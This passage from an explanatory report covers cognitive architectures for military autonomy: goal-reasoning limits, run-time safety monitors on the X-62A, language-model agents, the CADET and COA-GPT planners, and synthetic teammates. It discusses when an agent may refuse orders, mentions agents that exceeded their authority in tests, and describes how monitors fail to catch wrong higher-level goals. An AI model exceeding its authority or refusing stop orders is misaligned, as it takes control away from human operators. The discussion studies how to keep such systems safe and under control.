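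Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". Most agents that use it, he writes, follow a human operator's commands and consider other objectives only when the operator is unavailable, and then only within the operator's intent. This principle is sensible, but software can apply it only if someone has written the intent down. A designer could list the goals a vehicle may adopt on its own, such as waiting, retreating, refuelling or going home. Extending the search area, attacking something new or cancelling an order to stop would always need a person's approval.

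Small changes can also add up. In a formal model by Michael Cox that Aha summarises, each change is a function δ that turns one goal into another, so after n changes the original goal g has become:

g′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g)))

A patrol vehicle might approach a vessel to identify it, follow it to keep it in view, and then follow it into another country's waters. Each step differs only modestly from the one before, so the check must compare the new goal g′ with the original order g as well as with the previous goal.

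Another of the laboratory's systems, tested in simulated disaster relief, chooses goals for a team of vehicles and limits how each vehicle can carry them out. Each vehicle runs a controller that software has generated from a logical specification and that is guaranteed to satisfy it. For example, the specification might require a vehicle to have enough fuel for a trip before it sets off. The guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the specification leaves out.

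Aha would also like some agents to be able to object to an order, or even refuse it, for example when they have information the human operator lacks. An objection does little harm if the operator can overrule it. Refusal is riskier, and agents should not be able to refuse an order to stop, since that order may be the operator's only remedy when an agent's reasoning has gone wrong.

### Learned controllers in the cockpit

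Engineers can train the lower layers with reinforcement learning instead of writing them by hand. A neural network repeatedly flies a simulated aircraft, and the training process adjusts it so that it earns more reward. The result is a narrow controller that turns the aircraft's current state into control commands very quickly. It doesn't take the wider mission into account, so it works best as a skill that a higher layer can switch on and off.

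DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned controllers into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA (2023) reported that in early flights against simulated adversaries, the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulator's results. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights and progressed to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights.

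The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a safety pilot would have had very little time to notice a mistake and take over. The flights are impressive evidence that a learned controller can fly close to another aircraft without an accident, but weaker evidence of its skill in combat, because Kohler doesn't say which side won the dogfights.

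The team also had to work around the lack of formal methods for verifying such software. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the aircraft leaves out real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

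### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor checks the main controller's commands and steps in when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a familiar example. Monitors are attractive for learned controllers because engineers can verify a small monitor separately. Traditional testing of the whole system could take hundreds of billions of hours, according to an estimate cited by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*.

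Monitors differ in how they intervene. A filtering monitor adjusts the command slightly. A switching monitor replaces it with a prepared manoeuvre and then hands control back. A latched monitor keeps control until the aircraft meets set conditions.

A filter can work from a simple inequality. Let h be the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, and let ḣ be the rate at which h changes, which is negative in a descent. The monitor requires:

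ḣ + αh ≥ 0

The permitted rate of descent falls as the aircraft approaches the minimum height. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 100 metres a second, and one 200 metres above it at up to 20. If the neural network outputs a command to descend at 60 metres a second when the aircraft is 200 metres above the minimum, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command, which is 20.

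A real aircraft can't change its rate of descent instantly, so it may be above its minimum altitude but diving too steeply to pull out in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft in states from which it can recover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, Guardrails, that does this with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the manoeuvre now, finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way, and checks that the aircraft would end up in a condition it can maintain. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command, until the backup has full control.

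The team tried Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and area. It kept the aircraft within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a monitor with a reinforcement-learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A, and the monitor prevented violations after some tuning. A neural network may issue stranger commands than a test pilot would, so testing a monitor with a learned controller in real flight would be a stronger test than either of these.

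Test aircraft also have more than one safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test in which a neural network joins formation with another aircraft. A filter corrects the network's commands, and separate "safety trips" can switch off the experimental controls and restore normal handling. According to The Air Current, the X-62A's trips date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits. The last safeguard is the safety pilot, and the test stays well inside the aircraft's full range of speeds and manoeuvres to give the pilot room to recover. An uncrewed combat aircraft would have no safety pilot, so its monitor would have to be more dependable than a test aircraft's.

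A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers have expressed as measurable quantities. It can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude, but it won't detect that the higher-level controller is making the aircraft pursue the wrong vehicle.

### A shared interface and the BQM-177A flights

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) sets common interfaces meant to make it easier for a navy to buy an aircraft from one company and its mission software from another. Despite its name, it is an interface standard, not a cognitive architecture. 4D/RCS also defines interfaces, but it specifies the world model and planning inside each node as well.

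The US Navy has been working on these interfaces with the BQM-177A, a subsonic target drone that normally imitates anti-ship missiles. On 5 August 2025, Shield AI flew two of them off California. One tested software that translates high-level mission commands into flight control inputs, linking the deliberative and reactive layers. The other added some autonomous behaviours (Naval Aviation News, *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target*, 2025).

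On 11 December, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two real BQM-177A drones together, led by a virtual F/A-18. The virtual leader told the drones to defend certain patrol locations, and they responded when two virtual opposing aircraft moved in. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* reports that the event made major progress on the A-GRA interfaces.

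The flights went beyond simulation by testing control and coordination on real aircraft. But the opponents existed only in software, so the drones could not have detected them with their own sensors. NAVAIR gives no error rate and doesn't say how often people had to intervene. The Navy and Shield AI planned more development and fleet exercises for 2026 and beyond.

### Stale plans, conflicting layers and lost links

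A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres while a planner runs for two seconds, so the plan has to start from that later position. If the reactive layer makes the vehicle swerve in the meantime, the plan starts in the wrong place. 4D/RCS reduces this problem by replanning within about a tenth of each planning horizon. Frequent replanning does not correct an outdated map, however. If the map still shows a bridge that has collapsed, the vehicle level can produce 12 new plans a minute that all cross it.

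Layers can also have conflicting information about the world. For example, the scout vehicle's laser scanner might register tall grass as a solid wall while the map shows a clear track. The reactive layer stops the vehicle, the deliberative layer orders it forward, and the reactive layer stops it again. HARMONIC's fixed order of priorities prevents a crash here but doesn't get the vehicle moving. The deliberative layer needs information about why the vehicle stopped and a limit on how often it repeats the same order.

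Safety limits can also conflict with each other. If another aircraft approaches at the edge of the permitted area, the collision limit may require a turn that the area limit forbids, so designers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues note that filtering and switching monitors may alternate frequently with the main controller. A latched monitor avoids this, but it may keep control longer than necessary. The paper also analyses how a normally safe action can become unsafe in the wrong context or at the wrong time, such as a pull-up with another aircraft directly overhead.

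Lost communications are harder to design for, because the vehicle can't detect what it has missed. In 4D/RCS, each vehicle carries a "surrogate chain of command", its own copy of the nodes for the section, platoon and company above it. It can use these to estimate what its superiors would order and to take over a superior's duties. But the estimate can't account for orders that changed after the link failed, and two vehicles out of contact with each other might both take over from the same missing leader.

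Even an unarmed vehicle can be costly to lose. According to Aha, four Navy underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, went missing during a training exercise in 2010 and were found only after an intense search. One precaution is to give every order an expiry time, after which a vehicle without contact may pursue only a short list of goals, such as surfacing or returning to its launch point. The time limit should be long enough that the vehicle doesn't abandon useful work whenever the link drops, but short enough to limit how long it might continue a mission that its commander has already cancelled.

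## Language-model agents as a new kind of cognitive architecture

TacAir-Soar's developers spent about five years writing 5,200 production rules for one profession. A large language model can draft a plan for an air patrol, a supply convoy or a river crossing without hand-written rules, because its training text covered all three to some extent. On its own, though, the model only takes in text and returns text likely to follow it. It keeps nothing between calls and can't act on anything. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that supplies memory, tools and a control loop.

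### How a language model becomes an agent

Suppose a brigade staff asks such an agent to find a river crossing that a battalion can use before dawn. The control program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the staff's request, a list of tools and the latest intelligence summary. The model returns a structured query for every bridge within 20 kilometres. The program recognises the format, searches a map database, adds the four bridges it finds to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model might return a query for each bridge's load limit. The loop runs until the model returns a finished answer or the program reaches its step limit.

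In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues described such agents in the vocabulary of Soar and its relatives. Working memory is what the program keeps for the current task, and the prompt is the part the model receives. Long-term memory includes stored text, such as records of earlier tasks or pages of doctrine, which the program searches and copies into the prompt. The agent's skills are partly in its code and partly in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent acts on the outside world through tools, and on its own memory by retrieving something, adding a line of reasoning or saving a result for later. Each pass through the loop is a decision cycle.

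Language-model agents resemble Soar closely in memory, but less closely in how they choose actions. If the program trims an old message to make room, and that message contained the order to avoid the southern bank, the next plan may cross there. A Soar agent has the same weakness. When choosing an action, Soar keeps proposals and preferences separate, whereas in a simple language-model agent a single call to the model proposes, compares and selects, then outputs only the selected step. A developer can separate these stages by requesting several options and scoring each one, but this takes more calls and more time.

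### What carried over from the older designs

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a July 2026 review, compares ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for building language-model agents and 42 specialised systems, one mechanism at a time. The table gives its findings for ACT-R, Soar, belief-desire-intention agents and Sigma, an architecture that handles facts and probabilities in a single network.

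| Older design | What some language-model agents now do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Learn from results which memories to store and retrieve | A single rule that links how easily the agent recalls a fact, how long recall takes and how useful the resulting action is |
| Soar | Classify a tool error and look up a repair, or return to an earlier state and try another branch | An impasse that opens a protected workspace and turns the solution into a new rule with the right conditions |
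| Belief-desire-intention | Store intentions explicitly and detect when the agent departs from them | One set of conditions for continuing, suspending, delegating and abandoning a commitment |
| Sigma | Ask for help or use a tool when confidence is low | One estimate of uncertainty that carries through memory, planning and action |

Some features of language-model agents resemble those of older cognitive architectures but do less. Many frameworks save a checkpoint so that an agent can resume after a failure, but the checkpoint does not identify what kind of knowledge was missing or open a subproblem to find it, as a Soar impasse does. Likewise, one agent can hand a task to another, but this is nothing like a belief-desire-intention commitment unless the software records why the task is still active and what would end it. If a new message reaches the river-crossing agent halfway through its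 work, the model's next output may determine whether it drops the task, whereas in a belief-desire-intention agent a programmer would have written the condition for dropping it.

The review found that developers of language-model agents had often arrived at these mechanisms independently of the older designs. Its ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. Each rating describes the most advanced example in the collection, so a mechanism may exist in one research prototype but in no system that an army could buy. The review does not claim that adding the missing mechanisms would improve performance, but it proposes experiments to test this.

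### Knowledge from training instead of rules

Language-model agents differ most from rule-based agents in where their knowledge comes from. A rule-based agent can do only what its rules cover, whereas a language model's training gives it at least some knowledge of almost any subject a staff might raise. Language-model agents can also handle loosely worded requests. TacAir-Soar's pilots needed a restricted radio vocabulary, but a staff officer can describe a river crossing to a language-model agent in ordinary sentences.

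This makes it harder to establish why the agent made a choice. A good log records every prompt, tool request and result, so an investigator can find out what information the agent had and what it did, but not why the model's weights favoured the northern bridge. The staff can ask the agent for an explanation and will probably get a fluent one, but that explanation is another output from the same weights and may not describe the calculation that produced the choice.

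Mistakes are also harder to correct. A Soar programmer can edit a bad rule, but a developer usually can't find the equivalent place in a language model and has to retrain the model, add an instruction to the prompt or put a check outside the model. A prompt instruction makes a behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, and some agents have exceeded their authority in tests despite such limits. Missing knowledge is also harder to notice. Soar reaches an impasse when it doesn't know how to proceed, whereas a language model usually gives a plausible answer even if its training contained very little that was relevant.

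### CADET, a planner built from rules

The two approaches can be compared fairly directly in military planning, because the US Army has funded a planner of each kind. A course of action, one candidate plan for a mission, starts as a sketch on a map with a short written statement. A staff of three or four people then spends two to eight hours working out the supporting tasks, routes, timings, supplies, losses and likely enemy responses. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a chart with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side.

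The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) automated most of this work. Its developers started in 1996 with Army money and later received DARPA funding. CADET was a planner rather than a full cognitive architecture because it had no sensors and didn't learn, but its knowledge was hand-written like a Soar agent's. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd et al., 2016) describes how it worked and how officers graded its plans in experiments from the early 2000s.

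A planner entered 2 to 20 high-level tasks, the units on both sides and a map of usable routes. CADET used rules to break the most important and most constrained tasks into 10 to 20 smaller activities. It then assigned units and times to those activities, found routes, and estimated losses and the use of fuel and ammunition before expanding the next batch. These steps had to alternate because each affects the others. For example, a unit that takes a longer route to avoid detection arrives later and burns more fuel. A finished plan could have 500 activities, and CADET took about 20 seconds to produce it on a laptop.

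CADET also planned for likely enemy reactions. When one friendly unit passes through another's lines, both are exposed to artillery fire. A rule for this activity searched for enemy guns within range and, if it found any, added their fire to the plan as a likely reaction. That reaction triggered further rules, which assigned one unit to locate the guns and another to fire back. CADET stopped after an action, a reaction and a counteraction because going further added detail that was too uncertain to be useful.

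CADET explored only one line of events and didn't search for the best plan. If it predicted an enemy reaction that would have been foolish in the circumstances, a large part of the plan could be wrong. When CADET couldn't satisfy a constraint, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem, since a commander might accept the risk or know a way around it.

The rules for breaking down activities took the most work to write and maintain. A point-and-click tool let officers add many kinds of activity themselves, but some still required a programmer.

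The main experiment used five brigade scenarios from Army exercises. The researchers took the matrices that human staffs had produced and used CADET to make new ones, which a retired officer edited lightly. They also made a disguised copy of each, so that some human plans looked computer-generated and some of CADET's had human-looking spelling mistakes. Nine officers, most of them colonels or lieutenant colonels, graded four plans each without being told how they were made.

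CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4, on a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of a person's time, not counting the time needed to enter the sketch, compared with an estimated 16 hours for a staff.

The time saving is convincing even if the estimate of how long human staffs take is off by a factor of two or three. The evidence for equal quality is weaker. Nine judges graded four plans each, which gave 36 grades, or about 18 per side, with a standard deviation of about 2. The margin of error on the difference is therefore roughly 1.3 points, so CADET could have been a full grade better or worse than the staffs without the experiment showing it.

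Users also had trouble understanding the matrices. Kott and colleagues suggest that a synchronisation matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly as an explanation of somebody else's. CADET's matrices were unusually large, and some judges thought a staff had wasted its time on so much detail.

### COA-GPT, a planner built on a language model

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) presents a planner from the Army Research Laboratory that needed far less hand-written knowledge. The planner used two commercial OpenAI models without retraining them, GPT-4-Turbo for text and GPT-4-Vision for text with an image. The prompt contained a few sentences of doctrine, which mostly named the standard forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence.

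The rest of the prompt assigned the model the role of a commander's assistant and gave it the objective, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. In some tests it also included a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The model returned a named plan, a short account of the strategy, and one command for each friendly unit. Each command ordered the unit either to move to a location, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

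A person could review the plan on a map and request changes in ordinary language, and the model would produce a new version. In Sumers and colleagues' framework, this is a very limited agent. The prompt serves as its working memory and it has a set of possible actions, but the paper describes no long-term store of past missions, and the person's feedback replaces the decision loop. Once the simulated battle began, each unit followed its first command to the end.

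Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II with units modified to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. A friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy, which defended fixed positions while its one aviation unit flew a set patrol. The score was:

score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats − friendly units lost)

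They compared COA-GPT with neural networks that earlier researchers had trained for this scenario by reinforcement learning. The best of these had needed 112,000 simulated battles. They also compared it with a human expert who played 15 games, using a mouse and keyboard to direct the units throughout.

Without feedback, the text version scored higher on average than all the trained networks, and the version with an image did about as well as they did. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of the human expert's average. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the trained networks did. The expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest the losses may come from giving each unit a single command at the start, whereas every competitor could adjust its orders during the battle.

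The score partly hides these losses. A plan that gets four more units across a bridge and then loses all four has the same score as one that leaves them on the near bank. A commander would almost certainly not consider those results equal.

The feedback also makes the 3.4 per cent figure hard to interpret. To treat every plan alike, the researchers used the same two instructions each time. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. These instructions determine most of the plan, so the scores after feedback partly measure the person's tactics and the model's ability to turn them into commands. That ability is useful, but the scores without feedback are better evidence of planning skill.

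The sample was also small. Each version produced five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 results for each version are closer to five independent ones. All the tests used one map, against an enemy whose positions the planner knew exactly.

This evidence doesn't show whether COA-GPT plans better than CADET, because their plans were tested differently. Officers graded CADET's plans on paper, so they could object to an unrealistic timetable but couldn't see who would win. COA-GPT's plans were played out in a game that could produce a winner but didn't check fuel, ammunition or the many supporting tasks that a brigade staff has to arrange.

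COA-GPT was still experimental in the summer of 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July. Leaders can now draw on a shared map to show what they intend, and researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The program's manager said that it makes planners faster and more effective, but the account contains no measurements and doesn't identify the current language model. The 2024 scores may understate what the system can do, because they came from models that are now well out of date.

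### Thunderforge, as its contractor describes it

Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the Pentagon, is working on a more ambitious planning project called Thunderforge. In a post on the company's blog, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that teams of specialised agents will let planners explore many versions of a plan. The agents "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, test the staff's assumptions and keep the plan up to date as the battle changes.

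These are a seller's claims, and the wording shows that the simulations were still a plan in January 2026. Tadross and Jonker give no test results. They usefully distinguish promising but unproven abilities from robust, accredited ones, but they don't say in the post which of Thunderforge's functions belong in each group.

Running thousands of simulations in which the enemy's behaviour varied would address one weakness of COA-GPT's evaluation. If every run placed the enemy's reserves in the same wrong location, more runs would only make the staff more confident in a bad plan.

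Tadross and Jonker also want commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". They mean that commanders should set the intent and direct the agents' work without reviewing every piece of data. The Pentagon uses these terms more narrowly, to describe who selects a weapon's targets.

### Using a language model to write Soar rules

Some researchers combine the two approaches, hoping to get a language model's knowledge in a form that people can read. *NL2GenSym* describes a system, developed mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, in which a language model turns a written problem into Soar rules. The model can look up Soar's syntax and examples of working rules. Soar then runs the new rules, and a language model, in a second call, uses the record of that run to suggest improvements. The cycle repeats, and the best rules so far become examples for the next attempt.

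The test consisted of 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring one litre with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. The system solved 91 with a Qwen model and 86 with a Gemini model. A set of basic hand-written rules solved 84. A language model given one example but no feedback from Soar solved 55 or 66, depending on the model, and without an example it solved none.

The hand-written rules solved all 70 of the easier puzzles but only 14 of the 30 hardest. The Qwen version solved 65 of the easier puzzles and 26 of the hardest, and the Gemini version solved 63 and 23. The generated rules were also much more efficient, taking about 14 to 16 decision cycles on average, compared with roughly 27,000 for the hand-written rules. The shortest possible solutions averaged about eight.

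This comparison favors the language models because the hand-written rules were deliberately basic. One of the generated improvements was to predict the result of each step and reject steps that returned to an earlier state. An experienced Soar programmer would probably have included something similar from the start. The system also received the hand-written rules as its first example, so it only had to improve a complete solution.

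When the researchers removed the second model, which reviewed each run in Soar, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and most of the efficiency gain disappeared. Soar's feedback works well in this puzzle because Soar can detect exactly when a jug contains one litre. It could also detect that a tactical rule has a syntax error or never fires, but developers would need a realistic simulation or an expert to judge whether the tactic is wise. *NL2GenSym* acknowledges the gap between puzzles and real problems, and adds that the repeated cycles are expensive and don't always improve the rules.

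### A Soar agent that consults a language model

The alternative is to keep the language model available while the agent works. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a kitchen robot controlled by a Soar agent. When the agent reaches an impasse, it can ask a person or a language model for help, then store what it learns for next time. It can check the model's answer against its own memory or ask the person to confirm it before acting. A household robot resembles a military robot more closely than *CogRec*'s recommendation system does, because it has to connect words to physical objects.

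Lindes and Skiker had done little to connect the parts, so their experiments tested ChatGPT alone. In one, they described a simulated kitchen in text and asked it to identify the objects described by ten phrases, using eight versions of the prompt. It gave the right object in 55 of 80 cases, or 69 per cent. It was right all eight times about "the drawer next to the fridge" but only twice about the second cabinet to the left of the microwave, which requires more steps of reasoning. In another test, it suggested storing potatoes in the fridge and classed a house plant as perishable food.

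As a remedy, Lindes and Skiker propose having the language model translate a phrase into a short series of logical operations, such as "find the microwave, list the cabinets to its left, take the second", which the Soar agent would carry out on its own map of the kitchen. A person could then read the translation and check each step. They report that unpublished experiments in another domain looked promising, but give no figures.

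The agent can check the language model's answers only against what it already knows. It can reject the wrong cabinet if it has a map, but if it asks where to store an unfamiliar object, it may have nothing to compare the answer with. Its protection is therefore weakest when it most needs the language model. This is a more serious problem for a vehicle that has lost its radio link and has nobody to ask than for an agent in a kitchen, where a person can correct a mistake later.

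### Cheaper knowledge, and how much people can still inspect

Using a language model to write rules before a mission keeps most of Soar's advantages, but experts still have to review the rules. Once the experts approve them, the language model is no longer involved, and the agent's decisions leave the same record as with hand-written rules. If TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules had come from a language model and each took ten minutes to check, one person would need about 870 hours, or 22 working weeks, to review them all. That is much less than five years of development by a team, though it doesn't include testing how the rules interact.

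Generated rules may also lack the links to doctrine and expert interviews that TacAir-Soar's developers recorded. A language model can attach a reference to each rule it produces, but someone has to confirm that the document exists and supports the rule. Without that check, people can read what the rule does but can't tell whether it is based on military practice.

Consulting a language model during a mission saves more work because nobody has to predict every question beforehand, but it also makes the agent's decisions harder to explain. The record would show that the agent reached an impasse, what it asked and what answer it received, but the reason for the answer would remain hidden in the model's weights. This is more serious if the agent learns, because chunking can turn a wrong answer into a lasting rule. Designers could keep rules learned from the model's answers inactive until a person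 approves them.

Hybrids can probably reduce the work of acquiring knowledge, but the published results come from puzzles and kitchen tasks, and the reduction is smaller once the work of review is included. CADET's users struggled with plans that came entirely from rules people had written, which suggests that readable rules are not enough. A military hybrid would need to present its plans clearly and keep a complete record.

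The two Army planners suggest a practical way to combine language models with rules. CADET needed a person to supply the initial sketch, though DARPA once connected it to FOX-GA, a program that generated sketches by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate plans. A language model could now supply the sketch, and CADET-style rules could work out the supporting tasks and flag any unit that would arrive late or run out of fuel. The staff could trace each warning to a rule, but they would still have to judge whether the northern bridge was a sensible choice.

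## How the machine works as a teammate

CADET's job ended when it delivered a plan, but a machine that serves as a crew member has to keep adjusting its work to other people's. It can do its own task well and still make the crew perform worse. Much of the evidence comes from a simulated drone crew of three. The navigator plans the route and passes on speed and altitude limits, the pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera and takes a picture of each target. Nobody can get a good picture alone, because the pilot doesn't know what altitude the camera needs and the photographer can't change the altitude.

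### What a teammate needs to know

Suppose a software agent is the pilot and the next target is three minutes away. The photographer is waiting for the altitude, and the navigator is busy rerouting the aircraft around a restricted zone. A good human pilot would send the photographer the altitude without being asked and save routine questions for the navigator until later. If the photographer typed "lower for the bridge", the pilot would know which bridge. After announcing 2,000 feet, the pilot would hold that altitude or warn the photographer before changing it, because the camera settings depend on it.

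An architecture can do much of this with parts it already has. Working memory can hold an entry for each partner alongside those for the aircraft and the target. These entries might record that the photographer needs an altitude for target 4 and that the navigator has two unanswered questions. Some production rules would update the entries as messages arrive, and others would act on them. One rule might propose sending a fact if a partner needs it, the agent knows it, the target is less than two minutes away and nobody has sent it. When the photographer mentions the bridge, the agent needs its world model to link those words to the right object. To be predictable, the agent can store its announced altitude as a commitment and require itself to send a message before changing altitude.

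The partner model is limited by the evidence behind it. A silent photographer may be overloaded or may already have everything they need, and a chat window gives few clues about which. Partner models can also nest without end, since the pilot could also model the photographer's view of the pilot. Zacharias and colleagues illustrate this infinite regression, which a designer has to cut off somewhere. ACT-R has an advantage here because its model of human memory can estimate what a partner has probably forgotten, as the Naval Research Laboratory's robot did with interrupted storytellers.

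Nancy Cooke, whose laboratory in Arizona ran the drone-crew experiments, puts less weight on what team members know about each other. In her theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking consists of its communication and coordination, so a crew with all the right knowledge will still fail if it shares it too late. If she is right, a few good communication habits may help an agent more than an elaborate model of its partners.

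### A synthetic pilot in a human crew

The Air Force Research Laboratory built an ACT-R agent to serve as the pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes it as one of the largest cognitive models ever built, with 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One component interpreted typed messages, a second composed replies and managed the conversation, and a third flew the aircraft. A fourth maintained a description of the situation that the others used and updated.

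In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the agent scored 889 as a pilot, while human pilots in the laboratory's experiment averaged about 765. Cooke's team still predicted that the agent would do better on its own than as a team player. They expected it to send and request information at the wrong times, give its partners little help, and adapt poorly to differences between them.

They tested this with 30 crews, ten of each of three types. In the synthetic crews the agent was the pilot. In the control crews the pilot was a novice like the other two members. In the expert-led crews one of the experimenters flew, following a script for asking for information and passing it on at each target. The 70 participants were students aged 18 to 38, 60 of them men. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in a single seven-hour session and communicated only by text. (In an earlier comparison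 of 20 all-human crews, text and voice had led to similar scores, although a typed message waited an average of 10.5 seconds before anyone read it.)

The team score started at 1,000 and lost points for missed targets, slow photography, and time spent in warning or alarm states. The pilot's separate score lost points for alarms, warnings, and departures from the route or course. Efficiency at the target depended on how long the aircraft had to stay there to get a good picture. Two observers rated teamwork from 1 to 5.

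| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at the target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The type of pilot accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in team scores, 56 per cent in pilots' scores and 40 per cent in efficiency. Most of the difference in team scores came from the expert-led crews, which scored just over one standard deviation higher than the synthetic crews. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports as its main result that synthetic crews performed as well as all-human crews at the mission level but processed targets less efficiently.

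The synthetic crews' average was higher than the novices', but if the two types were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about 18 per cent of the time. Ten crews of each type were too few to establish either that the agent was slightly better or that it was no worse.

The missing data matter more. In four of the synthetic crews' 50 missions, the agent stopped interacting with its partners, even when they sent well-structured messages on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the team scores for those missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is defensible in a study of how crews coordinate when the agent works. But a pilot that stops interacting in 8 per cent of missions would be a serious problem for a real crew, and the average of 293 largely leaves it out.

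The agent's own score fell from 889 with software partners to 608 with people, so the earlier test was a poor guide to how it would perform in a crew. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novice pilots' did, which suggests that some missions went very badly while others went well. The agent got worse between the first and fourth missions, while the novices improved.

### How the crews communicated

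Cooke's group distinguishes pushing information (sending it unasked) from pulling it (asking for it). Crews that work well together tend to push more and pull less as they gain experience, because members learn what the others will need.

The synthetic crews showed little of this development. They averaged 14.9 status updates, compared with 19.3 in the novice crews and 25.5 in the expert-led ones. Between the first and last missions, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in the novice crews and from 17.9 to 12.7 in the expert-led crews, but stayed between five and six in the synthetic crews. The synthetic crews also repeated more requests.

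Cooke and colleagues describe this as more pulling than pushing. That fits the repeated requests, but the synthetic crews asked fewer questions than the others in both their first and last missions. They exchanged little information of either kind and didn't change much with practice. The group later analysed the timing of messages and found that the synthetic crews had the most rigid pattern, the novice crews the least stable, and the expert-led crews one in between. A moderately stable pattern is probably an advantage in this task, because a crew needs a routine for ordinary targets and some freedom to depart from it when something unexpected happens.

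The researchers tested this with "roadblocks", such as a new target mid-mission. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times higher for expert-led crews than for novice crews, and about seven times higher than for synthetic crews.

The expert-led crews are the most useful part of the experiment for a designer. Their navigators and photographers were as inexperienced as those in the other crews, but only the expert-led crews' team scores improved significantly over the missions. Evidently, one member who asks for the right fact at the right time can teach the others when to send it, which supports Cooke's emphasis on interaction. The expert followed a script, and such a script is fairly easy to write as production rules. However, the researchers didn't give the script to the agent, so it is unknown whether people would respond to the same prompts from a machine.

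The experiment also made the agent's job easier by giving participants a template for their messages, because the agent couldn't handle all the ways people phrase things. A current language model could probably manage without the template, but it would not automatically solve the problem of timing. A simple language-model agent runs only when the control program calls it, usually after a new message, so it may not run if the photographer says nothing. A developer would have to add a regular check of the partners' needs, and that check would need a rule like the one about an altitude nobody has sent.

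Trust is related to how well the crew is doing. *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) found that trust in the agent, which was played by a hidden person, was lower in low-performing crews than in medium- and high-performing ones. Bad results may have reduced trust, or distrust may have led to poor coordination. In the laboratory's ten-mission study of failures, which also used a hidden person, crews got better with practice at recovering from automation failures but worse at recovering from failures of the supposed agent.

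### Giving orders in shared terms

A wingman takes orders from its leader. *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft* (Jones, Wallace and Wessling, 2004) describes Helo-Soar, an agent meant to fly a simulated helicopter beside a human pilot. Army helicopters normally fly in pairs or larger groups, but running more than one of the Army's realistic flight simulators at a time was often too expensive.

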